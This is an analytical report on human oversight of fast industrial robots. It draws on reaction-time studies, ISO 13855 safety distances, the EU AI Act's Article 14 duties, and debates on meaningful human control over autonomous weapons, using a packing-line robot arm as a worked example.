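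These figures don't transfer directly to a stop button. The drivers had to steer or brake deliberately, which takes more thought than pressing a button, but the car told them when to act. A robot with an undetected fault gives no such warning. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* offers a closer comparison because it times the press of a takeover button separately from regaining control of the car. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button, and never less than 1.95. They took another 3.89 seconds on average, and up to 21.2, to regain control. This additional time matters for robots that a person has to steer to safety by remote control.

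An alarm would help a person notice the problem, but it would have to come early enough for them to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars whose takeover warnings came 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before the cars left the lane, a fraction of the time drivers usually need.

### Choosing a value for the calculation

Average reaction times leave out people who never react. For each of the four takeover requests in *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, two or three participants failed to respond, and the researchers excluded them from the reaction times. Even in the laboratory test by Woods and colleagues, participants gave no valid response to about 3 per cent of the signals. Anyone who bases a safety case on a published average should check how many people it leaves out.

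Road engineers have long dealt with this by designing for slow drivers. According to *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*, drivers react in about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds on average, but road design commonly assumes 2.5 seconds. The table shows how the choice of reaction time affects the packing-line arm, assuming the same deceleration as before.

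| Basis for T | T | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Highest speed with 0.5 m clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop (assumed) | 0.2 s | 0.53 m | 1.45 m/s |
| Alert person in the overrun test, slow arm | 0.4 s | 0.83 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Supervisor in the worked example (assumed) | 1.1 s | 1.88 m | 0.44 m/s |
| Slow reaction in the Japanese experiment | 1.42 s | 2.36 m | 0.34 m/s |
| Allowance in road design | 2.5 s | 3.98 m | 0.20 m/s |

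If the maker relies on a person to intervene, 1.1 seconds is hard to defend as the design value. A test at the workplace with unannounced faults would be better than any figure in the table. Without such a test, 1.42 to 2.5 seconds seems reasonable for a supervisor who is watching the arm and has the button within reach. A supervisor who is also filling in forms or walking around needs more time, and attention tends to fade over a long shift.

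### The same calculation in ISO 13855

Machine builders already do this kind of arithmetic for automatic safeguards. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known as ISO 13855, covers how far from a hazard to place light curtains, laser scanners, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices. A light curtain has to be far enough away that the machine becomes safe before the hand that broke the beam reaches the hazard.

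The safety company Pilz gives the formula in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the required separation distance, which must be at least 100 millimetres. K is the approach speed of a body or body part, for instance 2,000 millimetres per second for an arm or hand. D_DS is how far a person can reach past the device before it responds, and Z covers supplemental factors.

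ISO measures the T in this formula from the moment the device senses something until the machine has reached the intended level of safety, so it includes braking. This is different from the intervention time. The automatic stop in the worked example takes 0.2 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake from full speed, so T is 0.5 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers one metre in that time, and the formula adds D_DS and Z to that distance.

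The standard uses the distance the person moves and the worked example used the distance the robot moves, but when both are moving, the two distances must be added. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol, assumes that a person whose speed the system can't safely monitor walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second for the whole reaction and stopping time. During the automatic stop, the worker would cover 0.8 metres and the arm 0.525, so they would need to start more than 1.3 metres apart. If the supervisor stops the arm instead, they would need to start about 4.1 metres apart. On a packing line where the worker stands half a metre from the arm, full speed is unsafe even with the automatic stop.

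The 2024 edition adds calculations for moving hazards, such as mobile robots. It also describes speed and separation control, a safety function in which the machine slows down or changes course to keep its distance from people. In the formula, people approach a hazard and a device detects them. But it has no term for a supervisor's reaction, so it gives makers no way to count a watching supervisor as the safeguard.

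ISO 13855 also doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall, objects that a machine throws, or the failure of mechanical parts, all of which are dangers that matter for robots. If a robot's arm lets go of a box in mid-swing, neither the standard nor the stop button offers any protection.

### Why robots move slowly when people work close to them

Technicians who program or repair a robot often have to stand within its reach with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Beauchamp and Stobbe, in *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, the risk of accidents is greatest during this work, and reported accidents have frequently involved an unexpected movement. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* states that low-speed limits are meant to give a worker time to press the emergency stop before the robot reaches and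 crushes them against something solid.

These speed limits have little evidence behind them. In the 1980s, the American robot industry's standard and ISO both used 25 centimetres per second, which Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary". The testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories proposed about 15, and Japanese guidelines recommended 14. Only the Japanese figure seems to have come from an experiment, the one by Sugimoto and colleagues. At that speed, a robot travels about 20 centimetres in the 1.42 seconds that a slow reaction takes, and a technician's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres away during programming.

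The limit of 25 centimetres per second is also too high by the Japanese criterion. With a T of 1.42 seconds, the robot travels about 36 centimetres, which is more than the distance to the face. Beauchamp started from the same viewing distance and recommended a maximum of 17 centimetres per second for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the robot when the technician lets go. But 25 centimetres per second would have been fine for the alert men in the pilot test, since the arm overran by only about 7.5 centimetres.

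People also come closer to slow robots. Helander and Karwan describe another Japanese experiment, in which students positioned themselves as close to an approaching arm as they considered safe. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres at the highest speed, 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres at the lowest, 14 centimetres per second. At the lowest speed, the arm would cross that gap in less than a tenth of a second. Students in a laboratory may have been bolder than workers would be, but a low speed protects people only if they keep some distance from the robot.

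Slow, predictable movement is also less likely to startle people, who may then move the wrong way. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) recorded how often 29 people made involuntary movements near a robot at different speeds and distances. They used the results to build a program that slows the robot when a startle becomes too likely. It prevented such movements in five out of six validation cases. A startled worker who jerks an arm into the robot's path reduces the clearance, and the stopping formula doesn't allow for that.

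### Sorting harms by speed

With these figures, the maker can work out how much time a person would have to prevent each harm the robot could cause. That time runs from the first sign a person could notice to the last moment when braking would still help. The boundaries below are rough and based on the reaction times above.

| Time available | Example on the packing line | What can prevent the harm |
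|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.4 s | The arm swings at full speed towards a worker half a metre away | Only an automatic stop, or limits set beforehand |
| 0.4 to 2.5 s | The arm approaches the same worker at 0.3 m/s | An automatic stop; a person only with luck |
| More than 2.5 s | The arm moves oddly for several seconds before it comes near anyone | A supervisor who is watching, with the button in reach |
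| Minutes or longer | The grip tightens a little every hour, or the arm packs the wrong goods | A supervisor who sees the right information |

A supervisor who reacts to the sight of a robot colliding with something can't soften the impact. In the tests behind *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, contact between robot and object was generally over within 250 milliseconds, except where the robot responded to the collision by stopping. Pressing a stop button may still help if the arm is crushing somebody, although whether stopping alone frees the person depends on the robot's design.

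Machines can be fast enough for these cases. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters a high-risk zone. Its average stopping times were below 85.8 milliseconds, the calculated worst-case time to a collision. The paper's conclusion that the system can guarantee a stop in time is too strong, because the tests covered only 20 zone changes with one person and 20 with two, the averages don't show the slowest stop, and timing started only when the system sent out the detection. A maker who claims 0.2 seconds for an automatic stop should measure it from the moment the danger arises and report the slowest result.

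Harms in the second row are the easiest to misjudge, because a demonstration will usually succeed. An engineer who knows the fault is coming presses the button after half a second, and the arm stops well short of the dummy. A supervisor who isn't expecting the fault may need three times as long. It is safer to treat these harms like those in the first row and count the stop button as an additional protection.

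*Somatic Safety* (2025), a study of dancers with prostheses who performed beside robot arms, describes an incident seen from the third row at a workshop in February 2024. An operator held her hand over a red button as she watched a robot arm next to a resting dancer. The robot arm sank lower and kept moving, and the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the operator. The operator pressed the button when the robot arm came close to the dancer's thigh, about 17 seconds after she had first shifted her gaze to follow it. The robot arm froze, and somebody in the audience remarked "very close". The margin was small even under favorable conditions for human oversight, since the operator had no other task and already suspected that something was wrong.

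With slow faults, reaction time hardly matters, and the hard part is noticing them. People can be good at spotting a robot's mistakes. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five participants visibly reacted an average of 0.02 seconds before the error was fully apparent, but the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds and five people are too few to rely on. A grip that tightens by one per cent an hour changes too gradually to cause such a reaction. To catch it, the supervisor needs a record of the gripping force and a threshold at which to act, and can then let the arm finish its box before pausing it.

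The time available to intervene can shrink as a fault develops. If a camera slips a little further out of position every hour, the supervisor has most of the shift to discover it. Once the error is large enough for the arm to swing at the worker's head, the supervisor has 0.18 seconds to stop it.

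## Checking each duty in Article 14 against a fast robot

The packing-line arm is a good test of what Article 14's wording can require, even though the article will probably apply to it only indirectly, if at all.

Makers have little official help with that wording, so for now they have to work mostly from the text. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain which systems are high-risk, but not how to oversee them. Guidelines on the duties are to follow, according to the Agence Europe news brief *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes only its scope.

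### The general duties

Article 14(1) of the current AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must include suitable interface tools, such as a screen that shows what the arm is doing. The Act doesn't define "effectively", and most disagreements about the article are about what that word means.

Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The supervisor has little left to prevent if limits on force already make a blow from the arm harmless, but a blow that could still break a bone is one of these remaining risks. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a packing firm giving one supervisor three arms to watch when the instructions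 allow only one.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A fast robot arm beside a worker therefore needs more oversight than the same arm behind a fence. The provider can build the measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Recital 73, the lawmakers' explanation of the article, says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and ensure that the system responds to its human operator. On the packing line, such a constraint could be a speed cap in the motor drives that the neural network cannot change. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the supervisor decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals don't create duties of their own, but courts use them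 to interpret the articles. It remains unclear whether a speed cap counts as human oversight by itself.

### What counts as the robot's output

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the supervisor must have. Three of them concern the system's "output", which for a robot could mean a motor command, a movement or a completed task. Suppose the packing-line arm fills cartons with ten items each, making one movement every four seconds to place an item. The supervisor would have 40 seconds to review each output if it means a filled carton, four seconds if it means a movement, and less still if it means a motor command. The meaning chosen could therefore determine whether the supervisor can exercise those three abilities.

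| Meaning of "output" | Number in an eight-hour shift | Can a person interpret it? | Can a person override it? | Can a person reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command | 1.44 million | No | Not one at a time | No |
| Movement | 7,200 | Partly | Only with enough warning | The motion, but not the damage |
| Completed task | 720 | Yes | Yes, before the carton leaves | Often, by repacking |

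The Act's literal wording favours treating the motor command as the output. It defines an AI system partly by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a robot arm as an example of a physical object that the outputs influence. On that reading, the network's joint targets are the output, and the arm's movement is an effect of it. Hardly any learned controller could then give overseers the abilities in Article 14 that depend on output.

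Other passages in the same guidelines suggest that the movement, rather than each joint target, counts as the decision. The European Commission describes a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention. A single joint target that is replaced 20 milliseconds later hardly produces an outcome. The guidelines' example of a self-driving car refers to decisions by which the car adjusts its behaviour, which also sounds more like changing lanes than sending one signal to the steering motor.

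According to the guidelines, content such as text and images may technically be a sequence of predictions or decisions, but the Act lists it as a separate category of output. A chatbot's answer can therefore be one output even though the model generated it piece by piece. By analogy, so can a robot's reach towards a box, even though the controller generated it as 200 commands. This analogy isn't in the guidelines, which aren't binding anyway.

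Counting only completed tasks would be too lenient, because the arm can pack a carton perfectly and still hit the worker on the way. The movement is the best unit for judging physical danger, while the task is better suited to checking that the carton holds the right goods. In Baum and Laux's classification, a person's role also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision process. A maker should therefore specify the unit in its documentation whenever it claims that a person can override the robot.

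### The five abilities

The provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows what each could mean for a controller that runs at 50 cycles a second.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Meaning on the packing line | Can the maker provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | Know which items the arm handles badly; follow trends, alarms and near misses | Yes for slow faults, not for sudden ones |
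| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system | Remember that months without a fault don't rule one out | Yes, but awareness doesn't make anyone faster |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | See where the arm is going and what it is meant to achieve | Not for commands, partly for movements, yes for tasks |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse to start the arm, change its task, take over, undo the result | Refusal yes, override if time allows, reversal often not |
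| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Press a button whose signal bypasses the controller | Yes if the robot has a safe state, but often too late for fast harms |

**Understanding and monitoring.** A provider can explain only the limitations it knows about. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that companies building on another company's general-purpose model may lack the necessary information, because the Act's disclosure rules for model makers aren't detailed enough. This could affect a robot maker that buys a ready-made model and trains it to pack boxes. The robot maker can fill some of the gaps by testing the finished robot, for instance by measuring how often it drops wet cartons.

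A controller that changes while in use is a bigger problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If the maker freezes the network between updates, the supervisor at least learns the limitations of the controller that is running.

**Automation bias.** The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that inform or advise people who then decide. The arm doesn't advise anyone, so the duty matters less here, though a supervisor can still come to trust the arm too much. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes mistakes on purpose to test whether people are still judging its output for themselves. A robot's deliberate mistakes would have to be harmless, such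 as putting an item in the wrong carton.

**Interpreting the output.** Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", so this duty depends partly on the state of the technology. On a 50 Hz robot, the π0.7 model replaces its planned commands at least every half second, so a display of its planned path would be reliable for half a second at most. Its planner also produces target images, which show the result the robot should achieve and can stay in use for up to four seconds. A supervisor could see from such an image that the robot is about to put a box where the worker has spread out some papers.

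Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight requires judgement at least partly independent of the system, and that people lose this independence when they perceive a situation through the system's representations. This applies to a supervisor who relies on the robot's own pictures. If the arm's camera misses the worker's hand, the target image will probably miss it too, so the supervisor needs a direct view of the line.

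**Overriding and reversing.** Point (d) joins its verbs with "or", so the article probably doesn't require every output to be reversible. This matters for robots because an arm can retrace its path but can't restore a jar it has broken. AESIA's guide gives the example of a smart insulin pump. A faulty sensor leads the system to propose a wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it, after which nobody can withdraw it. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

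If an action can't be reversed, the supervisor has to refuse or override it before contact. Refusing is easy at the start of a shift, but an override during a full-speed swing would come too late. The supervisor also needs permission to use the override. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, questions several assumptions, including that operators have authority to decide and appropriate means to override. A supervisor who has to justify every stop to an angry shift manager may have a stop button but little authority to use it.

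**Stopping.** Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop, but it requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A robot can fail that condition even if the button works at once. An arm that freezes while pressing a person's hand against the table isn't in a safe state, nor is a two-legged robot that falls on somebody when its motors cut out. The words "similar procedure" allow other responses, such as opening the gripper or sitting down.

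*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that emergency switches will work for software agents, because somebody has to specify in advance which events should trigger the shutdown. This objection applies only partly to robots, because a limit on force or joint speed can trigger a stop even when nobody foresaw what would cause the excess. But such a limit would not stop an arm that gently places a bottle of solvent in a carton of food.

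### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's page *Article 26* gives the official text of the deployer's duties, most of which concern decisions that people can make at their own pace. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must use and monitor the system according to the instructions. If it controls the input data, it must keep the data relevant and sufficiently representative. For the packing firm, this could mean keeping the cameras clean and not switching to black cartons that the network was never trained on.

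If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

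It is less clear whether the deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that it need not, because the monitoring duty amounts to passive observation and suspension, and the general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. AESIA, however, states that the deployer must implement the provider's measures.

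AESIA's position fits the text better. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom makes sense only if the deployer must implement the measures in some form. If the manual for a high-risk arm requires one supervisor for each arm, within reach of the button, the firm can choose the person and the shift pattern but shouldn't be able to leave the post empty. A vague manual is still a weakness, because much of the deployer's duty depends on what the provider wrote.

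### The flexible reading

On the flexible reading, people must be able to oversee the system as a whole, but the law does not specify how closely they must follow single actions. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, so a provider could give the supervisor extensive control over tasks and settings but almost none over single commands, if that suits the robot's risks.

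The rule on two-person verification supports this reading. It covers only certain biometric identification, and paragraph 5 introduces it with "in addition", which suggests that the ordinary measures don't include approval of each result. Even for biometric matches, Recital 73 warns against unnecessary burdens and delays, and says the system's logs may record the separate verifications automatically. It would be odd if a robot's motor commands needed closer review than the identification of a person.

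Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the concept of oversight. In their view, an overseer needs preparation and a real capacity to intervene, but doesn't have to take part in every decision. They contrast this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might satisfy the wording of that rule by having an employee approve every decision unread, but the employee would not be overseeing anything. An attentive supervisor may offer better protection, even without approving individual decisions.

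AESIA doesn't expect people to intervene in every decision cycle either, but it says that the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance must be. The maker of a fast robot would have to offset the missing live control with more testing before sale and closer checks during use.

The flexible reading can go too far. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the Polish legal commentary site In Principle, describes a form of oversight in which people control only a system's aggregate operation. In its example, people don't analyse a system's individual decisions on pay rises and check only that the results stay within a defined level of parity. An employer can correct an unfair pay rise the following month. However, a robot arm that breaks one wrist in 100,000 movements may look excellent in the aggregate, yet at 7,200 movements a shift it would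 injure somebody about every fourteen shifts.

### The strict reading

Supporters of a strict reading can point out that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the abilities in paragraph 4 but don't appear in paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight, or in paragraph 2, which sets the aim of preventing or minimising risk. A stop button that always takes effect too late to prevent a blow is not effective against that blow, however well the maker has documented it.

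Two other passages also suggest that the supervisor must be able to intervene before the robot causes harm. Under point (d), the supervisor must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which seems to include when the arm is already swinging. *Recital 73* refers to intervening "in order to avoid negative consequences or risks", and intervening after an injury can at best prevent further harm.

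*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that checklists taken directly from Article 14 would be simple to apply but may fall short of the Act's broader goal of effectively reducing risk. The packing-line arm could pass such a list with a trained supervisor, a clear manual and a working stop button, although none of these protects the worker from a fast swing. A longer list wouldn't necessarily help, because there is no end to the items it could include, such as the supervisor's skills or a maximum time on watch.

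The European law scholar Melanie Fink organises the requirements of Article 14 around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her analysis, a chapter in a 2026 commentary on the AI Act. On the packing line, the supervisor may have full authority to stop the arm and understand it reasonably well. But the working environment is inadequate, because the worker stands so close to the arm that the supervisor has no time to use that authority or understanding.

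Fink's research mainly concerns public authorities, where officials may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without the time or understanding to influence them. Fink says this sets the human up for failure, and argues that oversight works best when somebody defines its goals beforehand and matches them to tasks that people do well. Fink also warns against weakening other safeguards because a person is present. For robots, this is a reason to give the supervisor slow decisions and protect the worker from fast movements by other means.

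The strict reading also has limits. Under paragraph 2, oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risk, which is less than a guarantee. If a person had to be able to prevent every harmful movement as it happened, an automatic emergency brake would be unlawful because of the speed that lets it save lives, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. Baum and Laux also concede that it is difficult to say how much risk reduction is sufficient, because there is no objective measure of "safe enough".

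These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the strict reading, in which the maker may count the supervisor as protection only against harms that a person can actually prevent. This version is consistent with the flexible reading's strongest point, that nobody has to review each command. The packing-line supervisor can count as protection against a steadily tightening grip, but not against a full-speed swing.

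### Whether each action needs its own evidence

Some people who work on software agents want oversight to leave evidence for every action. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, makes this argument, though it is a contributor's opinion and not the Commission's position. It proposes that the system should permit each consequential action, refer it to a person or deny it, and record the reason. The post also recommends risk estimates with a stated uncertainty, because a risk of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.45 means something different from the same risk with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

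The post's main example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each operation looks harmless, but together they can amount to theft. Similarly, a robot's joint targets can each look harmless but together produce a harmful movement. This is a reason to assess the whole movement rather than each command, so the argument for evidence per action doesn't require evidence for every motor command.

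Remy Wehrung, commenting under the post, objects that it starts too late, because whoever decided to grant those permissions together should have to justify that decision. Wehrung adds that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to people. Sirkkavaara thinks outsiders need records of what the agent did to check the original justification.

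The bank's method could work for some movements on the packing line. If an automatic check referred one movement in a hundred to the supervisor, there would be 72 reviews a shift, or about one every seven minutes. The arm would have to wait in a safe position during each review. The check would also have to detect a dangerous movement before it began, and it would miss a sudden fault halfway through a swing.

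Recording everything is much easier than reviewing it. If the arm has seven joints and each target takes four bytes, a shift's commands fill about 40 megabytes, and six months of daily shifts fill about 7 gigabytes. Camera images would need far more space. An investigator could use such records to find which command preceded an accident, though they wouldn't have helped the supervisor prevent it.

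Article 14 does not require anyone to produce evidence for each action. The post also describes the article as a duty on deployers, but the text sets design requirements for providers. The post's case for detailed records is stronger under the Act's separate rules on logs. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post by another contributor, suggests what would be worth recording. In its example, a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, and the question is whether the organisation could show six months later what the clinician saw and which version of the model was running. The equivalent for the packing line, a record of the supervisor's screen, the alarms and the arm's speed at the moment of a stop, would be better evidence of the quality of oversight than 1.44 million automatic approvals.

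### A robot that cannot be slowed

The choice of reading matters most when a robot has to be fast to do its job. Suppose a high-risk robot arm picks items off a conveyor belt and misses them if it moves slower than 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, a supervisor could not stop the arm before it hit a person half a metre away.

On the flexible reading, the provider may sell the arm if people can choose its tasks, set its limits, monitor its performance and take it out of service, and if other measures guard against the blow. The provider would rely on paragraph 3, which allows built-in measures, and on the qualifier in paragraph 4. On the strict reading, the provider would have to assess the risk of that blow without counting on the supervisor to prevent it. It could put the arm behind a fence, make it light enough to be harmless, or restrict the intended purpose to areas without people.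 If a serious risk remained, the arm would not comply with paragraphs 1 and 2. In many factories, the provider would end up using a fence under either reading.

The flexible and strict readings of Article 14 lead to different results for a robot that nobody can slow down or fence off, such as a care robot that has to catch a falling patient. The catch is over before a nurse could intervene, the robot has to touch the patient, and a bad catch could break a rib. Under the flexible reading, the catch itself could go without oversight, provided that clinicians review every fall and decide which patients the robot may assist. Under the strict reading, the robot would stay off the market unless there was proof that the remaining risk is low without any help from the nurse.

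A provider probably can't use the word "proportionate" in paragraph 4 to excuse a risk that nobody controls, because the word describes what the supervisor must be able to do. The flexible reading is still attractive, since a bad catch may be better for the patient than none. The high-risk duties haven't started yet, so no court has had to choose between the two readings. Until one does, a provider is safer if it can show that its robot meets the strict reading, because it should then also satisfy the flexible one.

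## What meaningful human control requires

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify how much a person must be able to do about a single fast action. Campaigners and diplomats have debated the same question about weapons since 2013. Their proposals don't bind the maker of a packing-line arm, but they describe in more detail than the Act what control could involve when nobody can intervene in time.

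### From a campaign paper to the United Nations

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In its paper *Killer Robots*, Article 36 objected that this promise meant little unless the government said what kind of control it meant. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every attack.

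Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. But a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, has little control over the use of force. A rule that only required a human somewhere in the process would allow this. Roff and Moyes therefore asked for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the potential to intervene, and a system of accountability.

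The phrase "meaningful human control" was also meant to solve a problem of accountability. The law of armed conflict places its duties on states and people, not machines, so some states see an accountability gap when a machine picks the target, as Reuters reported in March 2026. That month, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told a UN meeting that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

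The UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts followed in 2016. The group's drafts came to use "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful" to describe the required control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The phrase "meaningful human control" is still used outside the drafts, for example in the title of a November 2026 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

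### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American security researchers, proposed three requirements in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). People must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design, its testing and the operators' training must give people effective control over its use.

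The list doesn't include the ability to stop a weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre looked at past warfare, and soldiers have long used weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells. A definition of meaningful human control that excluded most of the weapons in history wouldn't help much in identifying what autonomy changes.

Under this account, the plant manager makes the decision that matters on the packing line, which is whether to start the arm with these goods and a worker half a metre away. To make it, the manager needs to know how fast the arm can move, how far it travels before it stops and how often the controller fails. The manager can learn all of this before the shift, so the arm can be under meaningful human control even though the supervisor can't stop a swing.

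A robot can be under meaningful human control and still be dangerous. A manager who has read the stopping distances knows that an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second can hit a worker before even the automatic stop takes effect. If the manager starts it anyway, that decision is informed and conscious. For weapons, the requirement of lawfulness limits such decisions, because the law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on civilians however well informed the attacker is. Robot makers have to look to machinery law for a comparable limit.

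The comparison with artillery is also less helpful for learned controllers. A shell's path is largely fixed when it leaves the gun, but the arm's controller chooses its movements after the arm starts, based on new images. The manager therefore needs to know how the controller behaves across a range of situations, which only testing can show. A robot that has had little testing would probably not meet this account's requirements, even with an excellent manual.

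### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They draw on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people have the control over an action that responsibility requires if the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory to systems of people and machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

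**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose the packing-line worker leans over the bench to pick up a dropped jar. Everyone involved would regard that as a reason for the arm to slow down. The arm's behaviour tracks their reasons if it slows down, but only the manager's wish to fill cartons if it carries on at full speed.

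This condition does not depend on whether anybody pressed a button. A supervisor with a stop button may lack control if the robot arm moves too fast for them to press it in time. An automatic limit that slows the arm when a worker leans in gives people more control than that, because the arm then does what people have reason to want.

Tracking can also fail when the arm appears to behave well. A network trained mostly on workers in yellow vests might slow the arm for the vest and not for the person. A tester could check this by moving a dummy towards the arm, first wearing a vest and then without one. The arm should slow down both times, and it shouldn't slow down for an empty vest on a hook.

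**Tracing** requires that at least one of the people who design or use the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Fischer and Ravizza's standard example is a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly when the crash happens. The driver is still to blame because the loss of control can be traced to an earlier decision to drink.

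A manager who allowed full speed beside the worker after reading the stopping distances is in a similar position, but the supervisor, who was only told to watch, is not. Tracing can also fail without anyone being careless. The engineer may understand the network but have never heard of the worker, while the manager knows about the worker but not the network's weaknesses, so no single person has all the relevant knowledge.

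The account does not settle whose reasons count when they conflict. The manager wants more cartons, the worker wants to avoid injury, and the customer wants unbroken jars. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to relevant moral reasons, which presumably puts the worker's safety first, but an engineer still has to decide how much the robot should slow down.

*Meaningful human control* (2022), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, tries to make the theory more practical. Among other properties, it proposes that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that test, a firm can't blame the supervisor for failing to stop a blow that allowed 0.18 seconds to react, but it could blame them for ignoring a robot's grip that had been tightening all morning.

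### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, described autonomous weapons in its May 2021 position as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon but doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what it will strike, when or where.

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It proposes limiting the types of target other autonomous weapons can attack, as well as the duration, area and scale of their use, and allowing them only in situations where no civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

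An example in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows why limits on targets matter. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature, so the commander's judgement about it stays valid for longer. The ICRC objects to targeting people partly for a similar reason, since a soldier may be wounded or surrender after the commander has decided to attack.

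Limits on duration and area help for the same reason. Less can change after a person approves the weapon's use if it operates for less time and covers less ground. On the packing line, the target limit could be a list of items the arm may grip, and the area limit could be a single bench. The manager could approve the arm's use for one shift at a time and limit scale by capping how many arms one supervisor watches.

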